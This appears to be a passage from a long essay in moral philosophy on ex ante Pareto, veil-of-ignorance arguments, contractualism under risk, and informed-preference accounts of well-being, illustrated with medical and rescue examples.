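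When people's beliefs differ, the principle of full information can lead a utilitarian to violate ex ante Pareto too. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale, x has a larger total than y in both states, by 12 to 10 in state 1 and by 12 to 8 in state 2. A utilitarian would therefore choose x whichever state she learned was the actual one, even though Alice and Bob both prefer y.

The argument also assumes less than Harsanyi's theorem, because Teresa need not follow expected utility theory. She only has to avoid choosing an option she would reject in every state.

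### The limits of the argument

The principle of full information is compatible with Diamond's view that fair chances matter. Teresa can count Bill's chance as part of the outcome, as Broome suggested. She would then compare an outcome in which each boy has 0.8 with one in which Bill has 0.65 but had a fair chance of 1. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not decide whether equal chances make an outcome better in this way. If they do, the risky medicine might be better after all, but because of its fairness and not because the guardians agree on it.

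If only Adam needed treatment, the principle would not help Teresa choose, because she would prefer the risky medicine in state 1 and the safe one in state 2. The same is true when everyone wins or loses together. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not challenge ex ante Pareto in such cases, and they think it is reasonable to follow it when only Adam needs treatment.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are more tentative about adults. If Adam and Bill were grown men who both asked for the risky medicine, refusing it might seem to disregard their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the men's preferences are imperfectly informed, and that the medicine belongs to Teresa, so she would not be interfering with a choice that either man has a right to make. But the point about information would also discount the preference of an adult Adam who needed treatment alone. He would be just as ignorant of how it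 would turn out, and nobody would dismiss his preference for that reason. The two men's agreement is weaker because they would disagree if they were fully informed. The point about ownership is stronger, but it concerns what Teresa may do, not which outcome is better.

If both men had appointed Teresa to act for them, she might have good reason to do what they both preferred. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that screening would do each woman slightly more harm than good on average, because of the tests and follow-up tests. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

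A doctor acting for one patient should not recommend a test if she expects it to harm that patient. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that the officials on the Task Force also had a duty to distribute health fairly. They imagine the officials taking money from services that help every woman a little and spending it on more accurate tests, so that screening becomes worthwhile for each patient. The officials might have reason to do this even if it made every woman's prospects slightly worse overall, because it would prevent many early deaths.

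### Does the agreement depend on names?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a different objection to ex ante Pareto, which does not assume priority for the worse off. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor called Penelope has one dose of medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. The doses are worth as much to each patient as they were to Ann and Ben. The receptionist tells Penelope that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late. Penelope does not know which patient has which surname, and she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. She can give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive or split it between them.

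| Patient | Whole dose to first arrival | Dose split |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

The table lists two people, each under two names. If Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, giving the whole dose to the first arrival gives each of them better prospects than splitting it, so ex ante Pareto ranks it above splitting. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, giving the whole dose to the first arrival is better for one and worse for the other, so ex ante Pareto does not rank the two policies.

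Mahtani bases this on a point Gottlob Frege made about the planet Venus. The ancient Greeks had one name for it in the evening and another in the morning, and because they did not know the two were the same planet, they could believe something about one but not the other. Penelope's expectations about a patient can likewise depend on how she identifies that patient.

Mahtani considers and rejects several ways to rule out all but one set of names. Allowing only proper names does not help, because Penelope can invent one for whoever arrives first. Using the names she has the most information about would make the principle arbitrary, since a trivial fact about Ms Smith could change which policy Penelope must avoid. Choosing the names that pick people out by their morally relevant features would require a moral judgement before the principle could apply.

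Ex ante Pareto could be defined so that one policy is better than another if it is better for everyone under at least one set of names. Mahtani shows that this definition turns the principle into a form of utilitarianism. Suppose six people can expect 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 from a policy, and someone has rolled a die out of sight. We can use the die to define six new labels, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. The expected welfare under each label is 2, the average. Whenever one policy has a larger expected total than another, it is better for everyone under labels of this kind, even if it is worse for five of the six people under their ordinary names.

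Mahtani repairs the principle by requiring that a policy be better on every set of names. The revised principle still applies when people win or lose together. Suppose a gamble gives Harry and Ian 9 each or 0 each with equal probability, and the alternative gives each 4 for certain. On any set of names, the gamble gives each an expected 4.5, so it is better by this principle. Even this weak principle conflicts with the view of a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare, because she scores the gamble at 3 and the certain option at 4.

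But the repaired principle gives little guidance about anyone else. Suppose Martha faces the same gamble and Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble seems better for Martha and no worse for Neil. Yet we can define one label that refers to Martha in the first state and Neil in the second, and another that does the reverse. Under the second label, the gamble has an expected value of 7.5 and the certain option 9.5, so the principle does not rank the two options.

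The repair has the same effect in Teresa's case. If we identify one boy as "the one whose sight the risky medicine will save" and the other as "the one whose sight it will not", their prospects under that medicine are 1 and 0.65, so it is not better for both. The repair also blocks the first step of Harsanyi's proof, which treats two coin tosses as equally good because Ann and Ben each have the same prospects in both. If we identify people by how the coin lands, their prospects in the two tosses differ.

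A defender of ex ante Pareto could answer that each person has a special way of thinking about herself, as "me". This answer suits the unanimous informed choice principle, which concerns what the patients would choose, not what Penelope expects for them. But if the woman in the waiting room knows that she came first, she wants the whole dose and the other woman wants to split it, so they don't agree. If neither knows who came first, both will choose to give the whole dose to the first arrival, but they will stop agreeing once they learn who that was. Taking the patients' own point of view therefore settles how to refer to them, but not how much they should know when they choose.

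### Knowing the odds or knowing the outcome

A person facing a risky choice could be fully informed in the sense of knowing every possible result and its probability. Adam's and Bill's guardians are fully informed in this sense, and they agree on the risky medicine. They can agree only because neither knows whether his own boy will lose. Each reasonably estimates what is good for one child. But Teresa has to consider both boys, and she knows that the risky medicine will turn out worse for one of them. The guardians' agreement gives her no reason to discount that boy's loss.

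Alternatively, a fully informed person knows which result will come about. One guardian will then reject the risky medicine, so there is no agreement. If people choose what is better for them, someone will likewise object whenever every possible result of an option is worse for somebody than the alternative. The unanimous informed choice principle will then not apply, just as it does not apply to policies Q and R.

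When interests conflict, people who know only the odds may agree on a policy, but they would no longer agree if they knew the outcome. Ex ante contractualists, who ask whether each person could accept a policy given their own prospects, think that knowing the odds is enough. They need to explain why without simply assuming that losses are easier to justify when people accepted them as risks.

As a compromise, one could define full information as everything that anyone could find out at the time. That is a sensible standard for judging whether Teresa acted responsibly, but a strange one for judging which outcome is better. Suppose everyone favours a drug that will cure most patients and harm a few, until a new blood test can predict who will be harmed and those people object. On this definition, the principle supports the drug before the test but not after it, although the drug affects the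 same people in the same ways. A government that wanted to keep everyone's agreement would also have a reason not to develop the test.

Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse argued in 2003 that nobody ever knows the outcome in the sense this dilemma requires. As Mongin and Pivato explain their view, what we call a final outcome is always a set of further risks. For example, keeping his sight might lead Adam to become a pilot and die in a crash. If agreement under uncertainty never counted, no agreement would count, including Ann, Ben and Cal's agreement that Q is better than P.

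Mongin himself calls this criticism powerful. It does show that complete information is an ideal and that we always rely on something less. But the uncertainty about Q and P differs from the uncertainty about Adam and Bill. Further information might or might not reveal that Q is bad for somebody, whereas Teresa already knows that further information would divide the guardians.

### Chances that no information can resolve

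Suppose the effect of the risky medicine depends on a truly random process, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Before the atom decays, there is no fact about which boy will lose, so someone who knows the odds knows everything there is to know. The guardians' agreement is then fully informed, and we cannot dismiss it as based on ignorance.

Mongin and Pivato's own proposal applies the Pareto principle to risky prospects only when the remaining uncertainty is "objective", by which they mean that everyone gives the events the same probabilities. This restriction may seem to support the reply above, but it does not require that the uncertainty be impossible to resolve. A die already rolled under a cup can qualify, though anyone could look under the cup. The proposal therefore avoids agreement based on conflicting beliefs, but still allows agreement that would end if people looked.

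In a footnote, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note Michael Otsuka's argument that a real chance may do more for fairness than one that exists only in somebody's mind. A random process gives Bill a real chance, but he has only an apparent one if the medicine was bound to favour Adam from the start. This gives Teresa a better reason to choose the risky medicine when it is truly random, though the reason is again fairness.

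The reply about random chances is correct for risks that really are random, but few policy risks are. Whether a woman of 45 already has a small tumour is a fact, even if nobody has found it yet. So is much of what determines how a patient will respond to a drug. In these cases a particular person is already going to lose, and everyone agrees only because nobody knows who that person is.

True randomness doesn't defeat Teresa's argument either. She only needed to know that one boy would lose and that she would prefer the safe medicine whichever boy it was. Someone who accepts both her priorities and the principle of full information still has to choose the safe medicine. If the unanimous informed choice principle applies to random chances, it favors the risky medicine, and an egalitarian has to give something up. Her least bad option seems to be rejecting the guardians' agreement, since each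 guardian considered only one boy.

Even if she accepts their agreement and ranks the risky medicine above the safe one, this does not commit her to any view about the medicine that is certain to favour Adam. To rank that above the safe medicine too, she would need Harsanyi's premise that a gamble cannot be better than all of its possible results. The choice between Q and R involves no gamble. Ann knows that R is better for her, and Cal knows that it is worse for him. We could make them agree only by imagining that neither knew which of the two they were.

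## Can an imagined choice supply the agreement that real interests lack?

If Ann and Cal did not know who they were, neither could favour Q or R because it suited their own position. Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance. People behind it know nothing about their own wealth, talents or special interests, but each still wants to do as well as possible. Since they all have the same information and the same aim, the same arguments should persuade them all and lead them to a unanimous choice under uncertainty, even though their real interests conflict.

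### Three choosers behind the veil

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, described an early version of the device, an impartial observer who has the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society. She follows expected utility theory, so she values an outcome at its average utility, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. With a fixed population, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, contrasts her with a rich man who prefers capitalism because he knows that socialism would make him a minor official. This is a personal preference, and to make a moral judgement he would have to choose as if he were equally likely to be anyone.

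Rawls's parties choose in what he called the original position. They must agree on principles for society's main institutions, and they compare social positions by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever a person's aims. Rawls gives them no information about their odds of ending up in any position. He argues that they would therefore follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best.

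The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a chooser who falls between these two. Weithman (2025) explains in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that this chooser has equal odds of being anyone. The chooser starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the total is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of gaining 10 adds only 2.5.

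Outcomes X and Z from the drug example can also represent two ways of organising a society of two people. X gives one person 10 and the other 0, and Z gives each 4. The table also includes Q and R, and all its numbers are on a common scale.

| Chooser | X | Z | Q | R | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, expected utility | 5 | 4 | 3.33 | 4.33 | X and R |
| Equal odds, r(p) = p² | 2.5 | 4 | 3.11 | 2.56 | Z and Q |
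| No odds, maximin | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Z and Q |

A society made up of only one of these kinds of chooser would be unanimous. But the first kind would agree on X and R, and the other two on Z and Q, because the designer has given them different odds or a different attitude to risk. With equal odds, the choice between X and Z depends on whether r(½) is more than 0.4, and not knowing one's own position doesn't determine the value of r(½).

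### Are equal odds a moral assumption?

Harsanyi defends the assumption of equal odds by arguing that someone with no evidence about which position she will occupy has no reason to think one more likely than another. In a footnote, he adds that the assumption could instead express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, find difficulties with both readings of the odds. If the odds describe the observer's beliefs, different observers may have different odds and so rank societies differently. The veil was meant to derive a social ranking from ignorance with as few moral assumptions as possible. If the odds express a moral commitment to equality, the veil loses much of that purpose, because anyone who already accepts that each person's utility deserves equal weight in an average doesn't need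 to imagine being somebody else.

The observer must also compare different people's lives, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where in the proof she does this. When she imagines being Ann, she adopts Ann's preferences, and when she imagines being Cal, she adopts his. She then knows how Ann ranks Ann's possible lives and how Cal ranks his own, but she still has to place both sets of lives on one scale. Harsanyi answers that the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences. With Cal's biology and history, Ann would want what Cal wants, so she can treat the comparison as one between two possible lives of her own. But knowing what she would want if she were Cal doesn't settle whether being Cal under Q is better than being Ann under R, and observers who disagree about such questions may disagree about Q and R.

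### Is it reasonable to look only at the worst position?

Harsanyi's main complaint about Rawls is that maximin is a bad rule. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin she must stay, however safe the flight is, because the plane might crash. Rawls agreed that the rule is unsuitable for most choices, but thought it reasonable when people cannot estimate the odds, they can secure something satisfactory, and the alternatives might prove intolerable. Harsanyi replies that maximin gives sensible advice only when expected utility theory gives nearly the same advice.

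Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If a woman must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, she acts as if the result she bets on were at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin, he says, acts as if the worst result were almost certain. This isn't quite right, because a woman who follows maximin would prefer a certain dollar to either bet, since either might pay nothing. If she cared only about the expected number of dollars, no single estimate of the candidate's chances could justify both preferences. She is ignoring the odds, which violates Harsanyi's standards of rationality but doesn't commit her to believing that the worst will happen.

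In Harsanyi's moral counterexample, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Giving priority to the worst off means treating the cancer patient. A follower of Rawls can answer that Rawls's principles govern a society's institutions, not single treatments. But then those principles don't settle who should get the dose in the original drug example either.

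Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and offers reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. In *A Theory of Justice* he had also appealed to the "strains of commitment", the idea that people should not agree to principles they could not live with if they turned out to be badly off. Cal would find it harder to accept poverty for the sake of a higher average than Ann would to accept a smaller fortune. This argument is better than the one from the decision rule because it concerns people who know their positions and have to live under the principles. But it supports guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum at least as well as it supports making the minimum as high as possible.

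Buchak defends caution by arguing that someone who imposes risks on others should assume they are as risk-averse as is reasonable, unless she knows otherwise. Weithman objects to the equal odds that Buchak takes from Harsanyi. To work out their chances of belonging to each social class, the parties would need to know how many people each class would contain under every principle they consider. He doubts that this information is available for all the principles. Even if it were, he thinks letting the parties use it would conflict with moral ideals that a society's first principles should reflect.

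### What can we say to the person who loses?

Suppose a planner adopts R and tells Cal that he would have chosen it behind the veil. Cal never agreed to R and opposes it now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical contract binds nobody, because nobody has made it. He imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would plainly be unfair for a court to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

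The objection need not threaten the unanimous informed choice principle, even though that principle also concerns what people would choose. If informed choice matters as evidence of what is good for each person, the choice of Q over P counts because Ann, Ben and Cal would make it knowing their own positions. Cal's choice of R behind the veil is no evidence that R is better for him, since he would make it only because he might turn out to be Ann.

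Cal never had a chance of being Ann. This weakens any comparison the planner might make between Cal and someone who lost a fair bet, since that person had a chance of winning.

Rawls answers objections like Dworkin's by saying that the original position only models reasons we already accept, or could come to accept on reflection. For instance, the parties don't know their own talents because nobody should favour a principle of justice just because it rewards his own talents. Rivera (2000), in *Moral Principles and Agreement*, notes that actual agreements cannot justify moral principles either, since power and prejudice often influence them. That is a good reason to be interested in agreements made under better conditions.

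The reply answers Dworkin, but it gives up the appeal to Cal's consent. The planner now offers Cal an argument about impartiality, whose strength depends on the reasons for designing the choice in a particular way. Cal can accept that she should ignore which person he is and still ask why Ann's gain should make up for his loss, as it does when the observer averages over their lives. Rawls rejected this step when he accused utilitarians of ignoring the distinction between persons. A planner who uses leximin ignores Cal's identity just as completely, but she chooses Q.

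### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's theory, known as contractualism, does without the veil. He set it out in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People know who they are and can object on their own behalf. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that only personal objections count, so nobody can appeal to the total, and a group cannot pool its members' objections. We should follow the principle to which the strongest individual objection is weakest.

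Nagel's method of comparing claims in pairs has the same aim. Suppose we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has a claim as strong as Ann's, so we should save her. If we simply added up welfare, enough headaches would outweigh her life.

Under both theories, a principle can be chosen even if some people prefer another, provided nobody has a stronger objection to it than others have to the alternatives. Nagel's measure, how badly off each person could end up, favours Z over X. Comparing only losses favours X, because one person loses 6 under Z and the other loses 4 under X. Scanlon considers both how badly off people end up and how much they lose. His theory rules out pooling the claims of many people, but comparing two people's claims still requires moral judgement.

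### Saving one person or two

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either an island where A is starving or an island where B and C are starving. All three have equally strong claims. Comparing A with B gives a tie, and so does comparing A with C. Yet most people think we should save B and C.

Frances Kamm argued that A's claim and B's balance each other, which leaves C's claim to break the tie. Scanlon drew on her argument. Michael Otsuka replied that C breaks the tie only if B's claim stays on the scale beside hers, which means combining the two. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, accepts Otsuka's objection and offers an argument based on votes:

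1. People whose lives depend on a rescue have equal claims to a say in the decision.
2. The rescuer should therefore give each of them as much influence as impartiality permits.
3. Majority rule does this. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only method that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets any voter break a tie.
4. If each person votes to be saved, B and C win.

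In Henning's example, the castaways radio the captain and unanimously ask him to toss a coin to choose between the islands. The captain thinks this is a mistake, but Henning argues that he should do it because their lives are at stake. If the captain cannot reach them, he should do what they would probably decide.

One could also give everyone an equal say by drawing a single ballot at random, which would give A one chance in three. Henning answers that if chances matter so much, people should be able to vote on the chances themselves. Suppose eight of nine voters want the first island to have a 90 per cent chance of rescue, and the ninth wants 80 per cent. If the ninth votes for zero, a random draw gives the island an overall chance of (8 × 90 + 0)/9 = 80 per cent, which is exactly what she wants, even though the other eight all prefer 90.

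Henning denies that his argument combines claims, because majority rule distributes power equally. If the captain ignored the vote, he would wrong the castaways whichever island he went to. This is a plausible account of what the captain owes them, but it does not show that saving two people is a better outcome than saving one. Henning himself says that a decision can deserve respect even when it is mistaken. For example, a friend whose house is on fire may ask us to save her stamps, although she would be better off if we saved her diary.

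When people have different amounts at stake, Henning suggests giving them votes in proportion to their stakes, except that very small stakes earn no vote. Between Q and R, Ann would have 5 votes and Cal 2, so R would win. If there are only two options and everyone votes for what is better for them, proportional voting gives the same result as comparing the plain sums. Only the exclusion of small stakes makes a difference, and it can produce a circle. With suitable numbers, people who would each lose a leg outvote one person who would die, and people who would each lose a finger outvote those who would lose a leg. But the person who would die outvotes those who would lose a finger, because a finger is too small a stake to earn a vote against a life. Henning accepts the circle on the ground that a different group decides each time, and so doesn't expect the decisions to follow a ranking from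 better to worse.

### A million children and three vaccines

Contractualism is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. In 2012 the philosopher Aaron James presented contractualists with a dilemma. They can consider the objections people will have once the results are known (the *ex post* view), but nearly every useful activity, such as building roads, eventually kills somebody, and that person's objection seems to outweigh any other individual's convenience. Or they can consider each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), but then it is unclear how their theory differs from cost-benefit analysis.

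James recommends the ex ante view. It still considers people one at a time, so a person with unusually poor prospects can object no matter how large the total benefit is. Fried (2015) is more pessimistic, concluding in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

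In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Rüger assigns a utility of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death.

| | Result | Each child's expected utility | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 | 0 |
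| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and otherwise dies | 9.99 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 known children die and the rest are healthy | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the others | 1,000 |

Frick first considers one child alone. Anyone who cared only about her would choose vaccine 2, because 9.99 is more than 8. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew. We could not say this to the families of the thousand known children under vaccine 3. The ex ante view therefore ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last.

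On the ex post view, vaccine 1 is best because some child is practically certain to die under vaccine 2, and losing a life is worse than losing the use of a leg. Adding up welfare ranks vaccines 2 and 3 equally, with an expected total of 9.99 million each, and above vaccine 1, with 8 million. So the ex ante view differs from adding up welfare, at least when we know who will lose.

The families of the children who die under vaccine 2 may still feel that society owes them something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of permitted risks should receive compensation. If a child's good prospect was enough to justify exposing her to the risk, her death gives the family no further claim.

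### When nobody knows who will lose

Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much importance to knowing names. Suppose doctors have tested the children and found that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly a thousand of them, but a computer fault has erased the names. The same children will die as if the names were known. Yet for all anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine.

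In his other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. We must let him either kill the hostage in the last box or injure the other 25, which would permanently lower each one's utility from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that a woman called Zeta is in the last box, contractualists will protect her, because her loss of 10 is far greater than anyone else's loss of 0.5. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, and every hostage is equally likely to be in the last one. Each then has an expected utility of 9.62 if the villain kills whoever is in that box and 9.52 if he injures the others, so the ex ante view favours the killing.

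The number of hostages matters too. With 20 hostages instead of 26, each would have an expected utility of 9.5 if the villain killed one and about 9.53 if he injured the rest, so the ex ante view would protect the person in the last box. But the possible injuries are the same in both cases. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid.

The opaque boxes act as a veil of ignorance. When everyone has an equal chance of every position, each person's expected utility is the average, so each hostage chooses as Harsanyi's observer would. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating, because it appeals only to each person's own prospects. The hostages' agreement also has more force than one behind an imagined veil, since their ignorance is real. But the agreement would end if someone opened the boxes, and by the principle of full information, anyone who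 would then protect whoever was in the last box should do so now.

The ex ante view can also favour one person over many. In Frick's example, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 others, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. That would save two lives on average, but none of the 100 has a claim as strong as Jones's, so the ex ante view favours rescuing him. Frick thinks ex post contractualists would have to let Jones die to save two others. Rüger replies that they need not treat those two deaths as certain, since the chance of at least two such deaths is only about 60 per cent.

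John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits many conflicts between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk, but perhaps not all. In Frick's mine example, we must choose between saving Jones and taking safety measures that protect the other miners. If there are a thousand others, the measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick accepts that once the number of other miners is large enough, we should let Jones die, even though none of them has as strong a claim as he does. To justify this, Frick adds a separate principle that considers the total loss of life.

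## What does "fully informed" already assume about a person's good?

Contractualists, who compare people's objections, and Harsanyi's observer, who averages their utilities, both need to know what is good for each person. People's actual choices are an unreliable guide to that. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines a man, Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would work and medicine B would be useless, but Ron believes the opposite and wants B. If his whole town shared the belief, their unanimous choice of B would not make B any better. Harsanyi thinks what counts is Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them.

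Ron already wants to get well and is wrong only about the means, but information can also create new desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tasted it.

People who know the facts may still fail to act on them. Harsanyi's example is Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much thought that the pleasure isn't worth the risk, yet rarely resists the urge to smoke. Harsanyi counts Jack's considered judgement as his real preference. But if a drug user decides, after equally careful thought, that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that judgement too. He also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness so he could think clearly. So the standard doesn't require people to put health or comfort first.

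### Three ideals of informed choice

Harsanyi first called these "true" preferences, meaning those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. He later added that the preferences must be genuine, which excludes a compulsive hand-washer's wish to keep washing and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable.

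The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for testing desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Adler quotes him, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind "in an ideally vivid way". Someone who wants to be a surgeon, for example, would picture the respect, but also the night shifts and the patients who die. For Brandt, the desires that survive this are rational, and so are the actions that best serve them. He wanted the procedure to rely only on facts and logic, without praise, pressure or evaluative language.

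Both proposals face a problem because full information may change a person so much that her new wishes don't suit the person she was. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self wants to work on a hard mathematical problem, but that would do the labourer no good. Peter Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. The labourer's A+ might love theorems and still advise the labourer to take up something else.

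### The same facts, presented differently

Suppose Cal needs a knee operation. He agrees to it after reading a leaflet that describes each step, but refuses after watching a film of the same steps. David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which can leave a person with different desires. Requiring the most vivid representation does not help much, because a film of Cal limping for the next twenty years would be vivid too.

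The effect also appears in medical choices. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Fewer chose surgery when the researchers gave the risk as a chance of dying than when they gave it as the corresponding chance of surviving.

*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) describes a woman, Jackie, who thinks her marriage is happy, although her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same situation and pities her. That afternoon she learns the truth about her own life. She may then decide that her life is not pitiable, because she also has friendships and projects that she had undervalued. Both judgements take account of the affair, and it is hard to say whether the first was cold or the second defensive.

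Campbell also quotes Velleman on a more general problem. Nobody can know everything, so to imagine a fully informed Jackie we have to imagine altering her mind. Many different alterations would work, and they may produce different desires, so there may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of this debate, replies that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better for her. The unanimous informed choice principle could likewise apply only when everyone would choose x however the facts were presented. But almost any choice would change under some presentation, so the principle would need to exclude unfair presentations. Someone would have to decide whether the film taught Cal something about the operation or only disgusted him. He had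 no false beliefs before he saw it, so accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter.

### Knowing many lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable because some facts about a life seem available only to someone who lives it, and an adviser who must compare many lives cannot experience them all properly.

Suppose Susan lives her possible lives one after another and remembers each. She can have only one first kiss, and Campbell adds that the news of President Kennedy's assassination would surprise her only in the first life that included it. Suppose instead that she forgets everything before each new life begins and recovers all her memories at the end. Each life then feels as it should, but she still has to rank them, and her ranking may depend on who she was when she started. An informed version of Susan aged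 20 may disagree with an informed version of Susan aged 50. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices.

Connie Rosati doubts that the adviser could have a point of view. As Norlin (1995) explains her argument, choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing whether to live as a caring, attentive person or a stubbornly insensitive one includes choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

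Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. This is fair but doesn't help a defender much, because if the adviser's preferences are supposed to determine what is good for someone, we need to know which standpoint she ranks the lives from.

Campbell avoids the problem by asking the informed judge which life felt most satisfying, rather than which one she wants. If several people could relive exactly the same experiences, they should roughly agree about which felt better, whatever their own values. But this measures only how a life feels. As Campbell points out, a judge might find that the most satisfying life open to someone was that of a serial killer, and she would presumably not want it for him.

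*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* also gives up the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for her. It argues that what counts is how she feels about a life while she is leading it. On that view, even a perfectly informed choice is at most evidence about which life would be better for her.

### Settling for less information

Defenders can also weaken the requirement that a person be fully informed. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. Norlin suggests counting a person as fully informed if she knows all that she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* quotes Mark Murphy's similar suggestion that theories with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

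This seems right for most questions of policy. Ann does not need to live two whole lives from the inside to know whether she wants a night bus outside her window. But a modest standard has to limit which facts count, and the limit can exclude the fact that matters most. Brandt set the limit at the scientific knowledge of the person's own day. Don Loeb objected that this makes what is good for people depend implausibly on when they live. A man who took a job in an asbestos factory in 1880 could have known all the relevant science of his day, and the job would still have been bad for him.

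### What does the adviser want?

A perfectly informed adviser may still give advice that serves the wrong person. Shemmer compares A+, a person's fully informed self, to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish shows what would suit John, and A+'s wishes may likewise show only what suits A+. In a harsher example, which the idea of full information does not rule out, a gay man's informed self has become a homophobe who is disgusted by his actual self and wants him to start changing his desires.

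Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for him, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Shemmer instead restricts the adviser to recommending what the actual person, or someone he could reasonably trust, could see a justification for. This works when the advice serves a goal the person already has. Ron wants to recover, so the adviser can justify telling him to take medicine A. It works badly for a person who has eaten only chocolate ice cream and would prefer vanilla if he tried it. The adviser cannot justify recommending vanilla without assuming that the extra pleasure would be good for him, which is also part of what the theory is supposed to explain. The theory then implies that vanilla is no better for him, and Shemmer takes this as a reason to doubt it.

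David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch suspects that philosophers choose the conditions for improving desires so that they get the answers they already believe.

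Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate forecast of their options. It corrects mistakes about facts such as what vanilla tastes like, not mistakes about value. Testers looking for someone's favourite flavour let her rinse her mouth between samples, and they need no view about which flavour she ought to like. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. This is a good answer to Enoch, and it explains why correcting Ron's mistake is uncontroversial. But it covers only information about the options. It doesn't explain why an adviser should be kind, or why we should ignore a compulsion that persists even when the forecast is perfect.

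### Learning or becoming someone else?

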